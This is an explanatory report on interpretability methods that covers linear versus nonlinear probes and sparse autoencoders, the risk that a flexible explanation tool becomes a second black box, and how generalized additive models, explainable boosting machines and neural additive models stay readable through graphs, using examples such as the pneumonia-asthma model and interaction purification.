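# When an interpretability tool is too complex to read: nonlinear explanation methods and how far to trust them

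## How a tool for explaining a model can become a second black box

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Some models, such as a short list of rules for granting loans, are *inherently interpretable*, meaning that a person can read them directly and needs no second model to explain them. For most large models, researchers rely on *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. This report calls the model being explained the target model and the separate method the tool.

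*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) defines interpretability as the degree to which a given person can understand a model's decision process by considering the model alone, and calls a model a black box when that degree is very low. The definition also applies to interpretability tools, since many are themselves trained models. Some are very large, and a person who inspects one may still not understand how it works.

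An explanation also has to be *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the target model computes rather than just sounding right. *FACE* (2025), a paper on extracting concepts from neural networks, treats an explanation as faithful if it highlights the features the model uses for its predictions. A faithful explanation can still be too complex to read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts a tiny hand-labelled circuit (a set of network parts that together produce one behaviour), which may be legible but incomplete, with a huge automatically extracted graph, which may be faithful but unreadable.

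### Weights, activations and interventions

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, each later layer turns that list into a new one, and the last produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) writes this as h₁ = f₀(x) and hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(hₗ), where x is the input. The list hₗ is the *activation* at layer l, and each number in it belongs to one neuron.

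The *weights* are the numbers inside the functions f. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed, while activations change with every input. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With weights 2 and −1, the incoming numbers 3 and 4 give a sum of 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The incoming numbers 1 and 4 give −2, which ReLU turns into 0.

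Anyone with a copy of a network can print all of its weights and activations, but the printout does not show what the numbers stand for, so researchers also experiment. In an *intervention*, they run the network up to some layer, overwrite part of the activation, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In a task used by Sutter and colleagues, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the network must predict the name that follows "Kristi gave it to", which is "Juana". A researcher can save an activation from this text, paste it into a run on a sentence where the names come in a different order, and see whether the predicted name changes. If it does, the pasted numbers carried information that the network uses to choose the name.

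*Ablation* removes information from a network, typically by setting neurons to zero or to their average value. If the output gets much worse, the network depended on those neurons, but an output that barely changes is weaker evidence that it didn't, because other parts of the network may have made up for the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of such methods, lists this compensation among the reasons even causal experiments can mislead.

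### Linear and nonlinear functions

For an activation with just two numbers, a and b, the function 2a + 3b is linear. Raising a by 1 always raises the result by 2, whatever b is, and the two coefficients describe the function completely. The function a × b is nonlinear. Raising a by 1 changes the result by b, so the effect of a depends on b.

Some distinctions cannot be computed by any linear function, such as whether two numbers a and b have the same sign. A linear function that did this would be a weighted sum of a and b, plus a constant, that is positive when the signs match and negative when they differ. It would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and therefore at their midpoint, (0, 0). It would also have to be negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose midpoint is also (0, 0). No sum can be both positive and negative at the same point, but the product a × b, which is nonlinear,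 has the required sign in both cases.

Suppose the network holds a and b but never compares them. A tool that can multiply will still give the right answer every time, because it makes the comparison itself. A linear tool would succeed only if an earlier layer had already compared them and put the result into the activation.

### Tools as fitted models

Like the networks they describe, most interpretability tools have inputs, adjustable parameters, and a training objective that scores each setting of the parameters. A *probe* takes activations as input and is trained to predict a property that researchers have labelled, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. An *alignment map* is an invertible function from activations to the variables of an algorithm that researchers suspect the network runs. Training adjusts the map until interventions on the network have the same effect as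 the matching interventions on the algorithm.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many and then rebuilds the activation from them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the quantity that training minimises, summed over many activations x, as

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Ex)‖₀

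The matrix E turns the activation into feature strengths and the matrix D turns those back into an activation. The left-hand term measures the rebuilding error. The right-hand term counts the active features, and λ sets the price of each one. (In practice a smoother penalty replaces the count, because training by small steps needs a function with slopes.)

The most complex tools contain whole language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a text description and another to turn the description back into an activation. The score is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). The descriptions are uninformative early in training and improve as the score rises.

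*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes all such methods in terms of a set of questions about the target model, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of how badly an explanation answers the questions. A method becomes complex through its class of admissible explanations. For a linear probe, this class contains every weighted sum of the neurons. For a natural language autoencoder, it contains every description that a language model can write, and that model's weights determine how an activation is turned into a description.

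### Why linear tools became the default

Linear tools are usually justified by the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If a network represents "this text is in French" as a direction, then a weighted sum of neuron activations measures how French the text is, and adding that direction to the activations should push the network towards French.

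The idea draws on older work with word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests that one direction represents gender. But the pattern was never uniform. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one well-known set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

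Another argument is that neurons begin by taking a weighted sum, so if information lies along a direction, the next layer can pick it up in one step. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a version of this argument. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) accordingly splits the hypothesis into two claims: that the middle layers store features linearly, and that later computation can access them linearly.

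Researchers mostly took the hypothesis as a starting point. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In their classification, far more papers invoke the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders and similar methods than look for counterexamples. They also distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute. The strong version is almost certainly false for today's language models, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, though linear approximations work well enough for some features that linear analysis is still worthwhile.

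Days of the week are the standard counterexample. Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the seven days in calendar order around a circle. No single direction captures a position on a circle, but linear methods can find the flat plane the circle lies in. Engels and colleagues therefore call the feature nonlinear only in the sense that it needs more than one dimension. Other cases depart further from the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network, an older type of language model, that stores a word's position in concentric shells, using distance from the centre rather than direction to encode it.

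Findings like these give researchers a reason to add nonlinear parts to their tools. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that standard sparse autoencoders miss concepts that are not linearly separable, and proposes a new design that can recover them. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin suspects that networks store combinations of features alongside the features themselves, and builds sparse autoencoders with an extra component to capture these combinations. Some results favor simpler tools. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's ordinary neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, with no additional training.

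### What goes wrong when the tool is flexible

One model is more expressive than another if it can approximate every function the other can and some that the other can't, which is roughly the definition in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026). A more expressive tool therefore never fits the training data worse, provided training finds its best setting. If it fits better, the target model may hold the information in a form that only a nonlinear function can extract, or the tool may compute the answer itself from other information in the activation, and either case would produce the same score.

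Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small network that predicts Othello moves. The probes were 99% accurate at predicting whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, but only 62–75% accurate at predicting whether it was black or white. The lower figure alone might suggest that the network stores the board nonlinearly. Predicting colour is another version of the same-sign question, because colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. A nonlinear probe could have combined the two facts and predicted colour very well, and a researcher might then have concluded that the network keeps track of black and white. The linear probe's failure to predict colour led people to look for a better description.

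The weekday circle has since provided a second case, involving a much simpler tool. Engels and colleagues had reported that mentions of earlier or later hours shift the representation of a day towards its neighbours, as if the circle were a continuous clock. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day and, following earlier work, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, so the points in between came from the fitting rather than the network. When they moved an early-layer activation around the curve at constant speed, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving along the curve had almost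 no effect on the hour the model predicted after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", though moving in a different direction shifted it by an hour or two. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states and that the ring is mostly interpolation.

They could find this out because people know what a fitted curve does between its data points. Nobody knows this about a neural network used as the tool, so a researcher might have to work out what the network computes to learn whether its good fit reflects the target model. The researcher would then face the original problem again with a new model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) points out that the usual definitions of interpretability assume the terms of an explanation need no further explanation, and that assumption fails here. Leblanc describes the general worry as a chain of stand-ins,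 each of which can be checked only against another stand-in.

An interpretability tool can fit a model's activations closely without explaining them. The notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical song of June 2026 about interpretability research, give an extreme example. A sparse autoencoder has more features than the activation has numbers, so without the pressure to keep few features active, it could learn to copy its input. The reconstruction would be nearly perfect but would explain nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that when several incompatible explanations fit, the chance of picking a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the class of possible explanations.

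### Three ways the chain might end

People can sometimes understand a complicated function by graphing it. A generalized additive model predicts an outcome by adding up one function per input variable, such as one for age and one for blood pressure. Each function can bend as sharply as the data require and still be readable, because a graph shows its value at every age or blood pressure. With some effort, this also works for functions of two variables. But an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and nobody can graph a function of all of them.

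Researchers can also restrict the form of the tool so that it can compute little on its own. Linear probes are the familiar example, and alignment maps are usually restricted in a similar way. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some unrestricted alignment map will match any network to any algorithm. But a restricted tool misses whatever the target model stores in a form the tool can't read. Choosing the right restriction therefore requires some prior belief about how networks store information, which is why the linear representation hypothesis matters so much.

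The remaining option is to leave the tool opaque and check its output by other means. Researchers can easily check some claims by running the target model. If a tool's output is that a loan application would have succeeded with a higher income, they can raise the income and rerun the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) reserves the term "inherently faithful" for tools whose central claim is based on such a run, and acknowledges that these tools usually answer narrow questions about single cases. The forum post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* applies the idea to much larger tools. It proposes training AI assistants on tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding the neurons whose ablation switches a behaviour off, and rewarding them for claims that people can test. The assistant's own workings could then stay obscure, and people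 would instead have a record of its tested claims, though that record would not show whether its untested claims are correct.

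## Additive models: complicated parts that can be drawn in full

Generalized additive models, or GAMs, are the best-developed example of complicated functions that people read by graphing them. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed them in the 1980s as a more flexible form of linear regression. A GAM usually predicts something about the world, such as whether a patient will survive, so it is an inherently interpretable model rather than an account of some other model. (Researchers also fit GAMs to the outputs of other models, which is a more disputed practice.)

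### The equation and the link function

A GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The inputs x₁ to xₚ are variables such as age or blood pressure, and E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with those inputs. If the outcome is 1 (yes) or 0 (no), E[y] is the probability of a yes. Each f is a *shape function*, which takes the value of one variable and returns that variable's contribution as a single number. The intercept b₀ is the same for every case. The model is a linear regression when every shape function is a straight line and g leaves E[y] unchanged.

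The sum on the right can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The *link function* g converts between the two scales. The usual link for probabilities is the log-odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of one half and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a sum s back into a probability. A model that predicts a quantity such as a house price usually needs no conversion. Insurers often use a logarithm as the link, which turns the sum into a product, so each feature multiplies the price by some factor. Actuaries traditionally use this form, as Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) note in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*.

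Suppose a model of death from pneumonia has an intercept of −2.0. For one patient, the age function returns +0.8 and the asthma function returns −0.4. The sum is −2.0 + 0.8 − 0.4 = −1.6, and 1 / (1 + e¹·⁶) is about 0.17, so the model predicts a 17% chance of death.

The contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability. The intercept alone gives a probability of 12%. Adding the age contribution raises this to 23%, and the asthma contribution of −0.4 then lowers it by six points to 17%. For a patient whose age contributes nothing, the same −0.4 lowers the prediction by four points, from 12% to 8%. A contribution of −0.4 always multiplies the odds by about 0.67. Readers of a GAM's graphs have to remember that the vertical axis shows log-odds.

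### Backfitting

The data show only the outcome, never the separate contributions of age and asthma, so a fitting method has to divide the outcome among the variables. The classic method is *backfitting*, which Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman introduced in 1985. For a numerical outcome without a link function, it works as follows:

1. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every shape function to zero.
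2. Choose a variable j. For each training case i, subtract the intercept and the current contributions of all the other variables from the outcome. This leaves the partial residual rᵢ = yᵢ − b₀ − Σₖ≠ⱼ fₖ(xᵢₖ).
3. Plot the partial residuals against variable j and fit a smooth curve through them. This curve is the new fⱼ.
4. Centre the curve by subtracting its average over the training cases.
5. Go on to the next variable, and keep cycling through all of them until the curves stop changing.

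Centring is necessary because the equation alone doesn't fix the height of each curve. Adding 5 to the whole age function and subtracting 5 from the whole asthma function would leave every prediction the same. After centring, zero is a feature's average contribution across the training data, so a point above zero raises the prediction relative to that average and a point below zero lowers it.

*EBM Internals*, a documentation page for the open-source Python package InterpretML, contains a made-up dataset small enough to work through by hand. It has three cases, each with a country and a number: Peru with 7, Fiji with 8 and Peru with 9. Their outcomes are 450, 550 and 350. The average outcome is 450, so the residuals are 0, 100 and −100. If backfitting starts with the country and uses plain averages as its smoother, Peru gets −50 and Fiji gets +100. The remaining residuals are 50, 0 and −50,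 which the function for the number fits exactly. All three predictions are now correct, and further cycles change nothing.

But if backfitting starts with the number, the number's function takes the values 0, +100 and −100, which leaves nothing for the country's function to fit, so its graph is flat. This second model also fits perfectly. The country can matter in one model and not in the other because, in these three cases, the number determines the country. Correlated variables cause milder versions of this problem in real data, which is one reason equally accurate GAMs can have different graphs.

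### Explainable boosting machines

Statisticians traditionally used splines as the smooth curves in step 3. A spline consists of simple curved pieces that join without kinks, so it has trouble with sudden jumps. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from intensive-care records, where one variable measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the gaps with the average, 332. A large group of low-risk patients is therefore recorded at exactly 332, and the risk drops sharply there. The spline model couldn't follow the drop, which distorted its curve from 300 to 600 and made it underestimate the risk for patients in that range.

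Decision trees handle jumps easily because a small tree splits cases at a threshold, such as age 67, and assigns one number to each side. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) reports the first large-scale comparison of methods for fitting GAMs, in which combining many small trees gave the best results. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released an implementation of this idea, the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), with *InterpretML*. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the EBM training procedure step by step.

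The algorithm first sorts the values of each continuous variable into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. It then grows a shallow tree that may split only on the first variable. It multiplies the tree's predictions by a small number called the learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds them to the first variable's shape function. Next it grows a tree on the second variable to predict what remains unexplained. After the last variable it returns to the first, repeating the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Adding small models that each correct the errors of the previous ones is called *boosting*, and visiting the variables in a fixed rotation is called *round-robin* order.

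For outcomes that need a link function, each tree predicts a slightly different kind of residual, the direction in which the score should move to reduce the error. With a yes-or-no outcome and the standard loss, this is the outcome minus the predicted probability. If the model predicted a 17% risk of death and the patient died, the residual is 0.83.

The low learning rate reduces the effect of variable order that occurs in backfitting. Each step assigns only a hundredth of a pattern to the first variable before moving on to the others, so correlated variables end up sharing it. For the case from Fiji, backfitting assigned the whole +100 to whichever variable came first. When InterpretML fitted an EBM to the same three cases, the model assigned +84.6 to the country and +15.4 to the number.

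The trees also depend on which cases are in the training data. To reduce this dependence, the algorithm trains on many random subsets and averages the results, which is called *bagging*. The spread between runs provides error bars for the graphs. The default number of runs has varied between releases, with 14 in InterpretML's guide to its settings and 16 in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. For the best accuracy and interpretability, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues recommended 100 runs of 5,000 cycles, with 100 resampled trees in each step. At those settings, up to 50 million trees contribute to a single shape function.

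All of these trees can be added up into a short table. Suppose one tree adds −0.01 below age 67 and +0.02 from 67 upwards, and another adds nothing below 86 and +0.01 from 86 upwards. Together they add −0.01 below 67, +0.02 from 67 to 85, and +0.03 from 86 upwards. Adding more trees on age or averaging over the bagged runs would only change the number in each bin. The finished function is a list of one number per bin, with at most 1,024 bins by default, and the software can discard the trees. This works because each tree uses a single variable. A tree that split on age and then on asthma would not fit into either variable's table.

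To make a prediction, the software finds the bin containing each variable's value, looks up that bin's number, adds the numbers to the intercept and applies the inverse link function. InterpretML confirms that the numbers in the tables are identical to the heights of the plotted graphs.

Since February 2024, the software has by default mixed greedy steps into its round-robin training and begun with rounds that smooth the curves. Each greedy step updates the variable expected to give the largest improvement. According to InterpretML, this can change the graphs. Users can switch off the greedy steps to get something close to the old behaviour. The trained model still collapses into tables as before.

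EBMs lose little accuracy compared with unrestricted boosted-tree methods, whose trees can combine variables freely. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues compared EBMs with one popular method of this kind, XGBoost, using default settings for both. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The EBM did slightly better at predicting high incomes (0.928 against 0.922) and slightly worse at detecting credit fraud (0.975 against 0.981). But Nori, Caruana and colleagues found that LightGBM, another unrestricted method, beat ordinary EBMs in more than half of their experiments.

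### Neural additive models

A shape function can also be a neural network. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model of that name, in which each variable has its own network. The network takes only that variable's value and returns the variable's contribution. Training adjusts all the networks together by following the slope of the error downhill, as in ordinary deep learning. The software then centres each function, as in backfitting.

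One design in the paper has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons, or about 6,400 adjustable numbers for each input variable. The curves these networks learned were too smooth. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with 100 evenly spaced input values, each assigned a random probability of a yes, so the ideal function jumped at every point. A standard network with 1,024 hidden neurons still learned a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data. The network was large enough to represent the jumps, so the problem lay in the training.

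Agarwal and colleagues addressed this with a new kind of neuron that computes f(eʷ(x − b)), where w and b are adjustable and f is a capped version of ReLU. Because the weight is in an exponent, a small change in w can make the slope extremely steep. Networks of these neurons followed the jumps much better but overfit easily, so the researchers added several kinds of regularization, penalties and random disruptions that discourage needless detail.

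The table gives prediction errors (lower is better) from their tests on California house prices and on credit scores. The last two methods can combine variables freely.

| Model | House prices | Credit scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.492 | 3.324 |

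Most of the improvement over linear regression comes from letting the curves bend, although the gap between the additive models and the deep network on house prices is not small. The graph for longitude suggests a reason for this gap. Its curve jumps around the positions of San Francisco and Los Angeles, but an additive model has to give the same contribution to every house at a given longitude. Redding, a much smaller city about 300 kilometres north of San Francisco, lies at almost the same longitude and gets the same jump. The model can compensate through latitude, but only by the same amount for every house at a given latitude.

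### Why a graph is enough

A function of one variable pairs each input value with one output value, and its graph shows all the pairs. Readers can therefore study the graph instead of the 50 million trees in an EBM, which nobody could understand by reading, or the 6,400 numbers in a small neural network, which are hardly easier. If a collection of trees, a neural network and a pencil line have the same graph, they are the same function, and replacing one with another changes no prediction. The complexity of the trees or the network affects which curve training produces, but has no further effect on predictions.

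For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues call the graphs of a neural additive model (NAM) "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction", as distinct from an explanation. Leblanc's worry about chains of stand-ins doesn't apply here. A person could delete the networks, keep the graphs, and compute the same predictions with a ruler and a calculator, up to the precision of the drawing.

An EBM's function has a finite number of steps, so a plot can show it exactly. A neural additive model's function is continuous, but software evaluates it at only a limited number of points to plot it. The plot could miss a spike narrower than the spacing between points, and the special neurons are there to allow such steep changes. However, it is easy to plot a suspicious region more finely because the function has only one input.

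Agarwal and colleagues point out that GAMs are interpretable only if their input variables are. A doctor can make sense of a curve for age, but would learn little from an equally complete curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray or for one neuron in a language model.

The argument depends most on the variables not interacting. Two variables *interact* if their joint effect is not the sum of separate effects. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. Here x₁ and x₃ don't interact, even though they share a logarithm, because log(x₁²x₃) equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃). Only x₂ and x₃ interact, through the product x₂x₃.

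Whether a and b have the same sign is another interaction, so a GAM fails on it just as a linear function does, however flexible its curves. The sum f₁(a) + f₂(b) would have to be high at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and low at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is impossible because the two sums that should be high and the two that should be low have the same total, f₁(1) + f₁(−1) + f₂(1) + f₂(−1).

A function of both variables, f₁₂(a, b), solves the problem, and we can still draw it, usually as a heat map with one variable on each axis and colour showing the contribution. Like a curve, the heat map shows every value of the function. Lou and colleagues therefore argue that a GAM remains intelligible with selected pairwise terms added, though these terms create new difficulties.

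A function of three variables usually doesn't fit in one heat map. EBMs use up to 64 bins per variable for interactions by default. At that resolution, a function of one variable has 64 values, and a function of two has 4,096, which fit in one heat map. A function of three has 262,144, which take 64 heat maps, and a function of ten has more than a billion billion. In principle, the 64 heat maps still show the whole three-variable function, and if the third variable is only yes or no, two heat maps side by side are quite readable. But to see how a continuous third variable changes the interaction of the other two, a reader has to compare each spot across all 64 maps.

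The EBM software reflects this limit. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* adds ten three-variable terms to a model that predicts income from census data, and the program warns that it will not graph them. It can still report exactly how much each term contributes for a given person, but no graph shows the term's contribution for everyone else. The gain in accuracy was tiny. The prediction error (log loss) was 0.2723 with single variables only, 0.2718 after adding pairs and 0.2715 after adding triples.

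Some newer models keep one component per variable but no longer restrict it to a fixed curve. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) assigns several small networks to each variable and mixes their outputs with weights that depend on the context. The same age can then contribute differently for different patients, so a single graph of age no longer shows everything the model does with it.

### The pneumonia model

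The best-known demonstration of what these graphs are good for began with a project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a GAM with straight lines and the log-odds link.

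Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A model that scores these patients as low risk would recommend sending them home, although their risk without hospital care is much higher than average.

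The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant patients also received especially aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, in which the asthma pattern was a single visible number.

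About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a tree-based GAM to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. The model had one graph for each variable and 10 heat maps. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which also use many trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model recovered most of their advantage.

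The graph for asthma was again below zero. Two other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Nobody on the 1990s project had noticed these two effects, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, with high risk at very low and very high rates and no change between 40 and 120. No patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospitals had apparently entered 0 when they considered the rate normal or hadn't measured it, and 91% of patients had that value.

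Because doctors can read the model, they can also edit it. They can remove the asthma graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. For the patient in the earlier example, removing the asthma contribution of −0.4 raises the predicted risk from 17% to 23%, and replacing it with +0.4 raises the risk to 31%. Because the graphs are centred, removing one does not bias the predictions overall.

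Such a repair may be incomplete, since other variables can carry part of the same pattern. A patient with asthma may also have a record of chronic lung disease, which has its own misleading graph. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could make matters worse, because training might shift more of the pattern onto variables that correlate with asthma. InterpretML's documentation gives a similar warning about forcing a curve to only rise or only fall during training. It recommends changing the curve afterwards, because a constraint during training may shift the effect onto a correlated variable and hide the problem.

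The graphs also don't show why a pattern exists. The asthma graph is perfectly faithful, since the model does lower its prediction for patients with asthma. Someone who concludes from it that asthma protects people from pneumonia has read the model correctly but is wrong about the medicine. Cancer raises the predicted risk for plausible medical reasons, but the graphs alone don't distinguish that pattern from the asthma one. People recognised the asthma pattern as dangerous because they already knew something about asthma and how hospitals treat it.

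The age graph has details that nobody has explained. The contribution is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50 and rises to zero at around 70, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity or health insurance. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artifact, since the error bars are wider there. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persists. This could rule out chance, but the jump could still come from a variable that nobody recorded. A randomized experiment could separate the effect of a disease from the effect of its treatment, but for pneumonia patients with asthma it would mean withholding intensive care from some of them.

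## Where additive models stop being readable

The pneumonia model's 46 variables form 1,035 pairs, but only 10 of them had heat maps. The model's graphs give its exact predictions, but readers usually want to know what each variable does, and a single graph may not show this.

### Choosing the pairs

Lou and colleagues call a GAM with selected pairs a GA²M and write it as

g(E[y]) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

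The first sum contains the curves and the second the heat maps. With n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which comes to 45 for 10 variables, 4,950 for 100, and about 12.5 million for 5,000, the size of the largest problem in their tests. Fitting a heat map for every pair would take far too long, so they rank the pairs with a cheap test called FAST:

1. Fit the curves for single variables and compute the residuals.
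2. For each pair, cut the range of each variable once. The two cuts divide the heat map into four rectangles. Predict the average residual in each rectangle.
3. Try all positions of the cuts and record the smallest squared error.
4. Rank the pairs by this error, keep as many of the best as the computer can handle, and fit full heat maps for them to the residuals. The curves stay fixed.

Four rectangles are enough to detect the same-sign pattern, because with both cuts at zero, the average residual is high in two diagonally opposite rectangles and low in the other two.

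On an artificial problem with 10,000 cases, FAST ranked ten of the eleven true pairs at the top. It took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves, while the most accurate existing method took almost a week. The ranking gets worse with many pairs and little data. In simulations with 100 variables, FAST needed a million cases or more to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one.

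Correlated variables also produce false pairs. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₆ closely follows x₁, then x₂ and x₆ will seem to interact too. When Lou and colleagues set up this case, the false pair could pass the ranking, but its heat map quickly lost weight as training continued.

Adding the pairs to GAMs reduced the average error by 16% on five datasets with numerical outcomes and by 19% on five with yes-or-no outcomes. Random forests, which can combine any number of variables, reduced it by 17% and 21%. On a telecommunications dataset, adding the pairs reduced the error from 21.6 to 10.6.

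However, the models for the five datasets with the most variables each contained 1,000 heat maps. Lou and colleagues rank the terms by how much they vary across cases, and for one dataset they display the top ten curves and the top ten heat maps. A reader could inspect any of the other 990 heat maps, but inspecting all of them at a minute each would take more than 16 hours. In the telecommunications model, each variable appears in about 40 heat maps on average, and a reader would have to combine all of them with the variable's curve to learn its effect.

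### One function, several sets of graphs

A single heat map is enough to make the curves ambiguous. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are yes-or-no variables, coded as 1 and 0, and a model's score is their product, so it is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. One way to draw this model is with two flat curves and a heat map with a 1 in one corner. A reader would conclude that neither variable has any effect on its own.

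Now suppose that the variables are independent and that each is 1 in half of all cases. The same product can be written as

x₁x₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

In this version each variable has a curve that rises by 0.5, and the heat map contains only the remainder.

| x₁ | x₂ | Intercept | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Heat map | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
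| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

In a third version, both curves rise by 1 and the heat map subtracts 1 whenever at least one variable is 1. All three versions make identical predictions, but the first heat map looks like "and", the second like "same or different", and the third like "or" with its sign reversed.

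Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a rule for choosing among such versions. An effect belongs in a heat map only if no function of fewer variables can express it. They call what remains a pure interaction. Their algorithm for finding it, purification, works on any model made of tables, including EBMs. It subtracts each row's average from the cells in that row of the heat map and adds it to the row variable's curve, then does the same with the columns.

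For the product, the heat map starts with the row (0, 0) for x₁ = 0 and the row (0, 1) for x₁ = 1. The algorithm moves the row averages, 0 and 0.5, to the curve for x₁, which leaves the rows (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). It then moves the column averages, now −0.25 and 0.25, to the curve for x₂, which leaves (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). Finally, it centres the curve for x₁ by moving its average of 0.25 into the intercept, which gives the version in the table.

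The averages have to be weighted by how common each combination of values is, so the purified graphs depend on the data as well as the model. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score when x₂ is 1 and nothing otherwise. The curve for x₁ shows the average of these effects, so it rises by 0.9 instead of 0.5 if x₂ is 1 in 90% of cases rather than half. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model and have different graphs for x₁, each correctly showing the average effect among that hospital's own patients.

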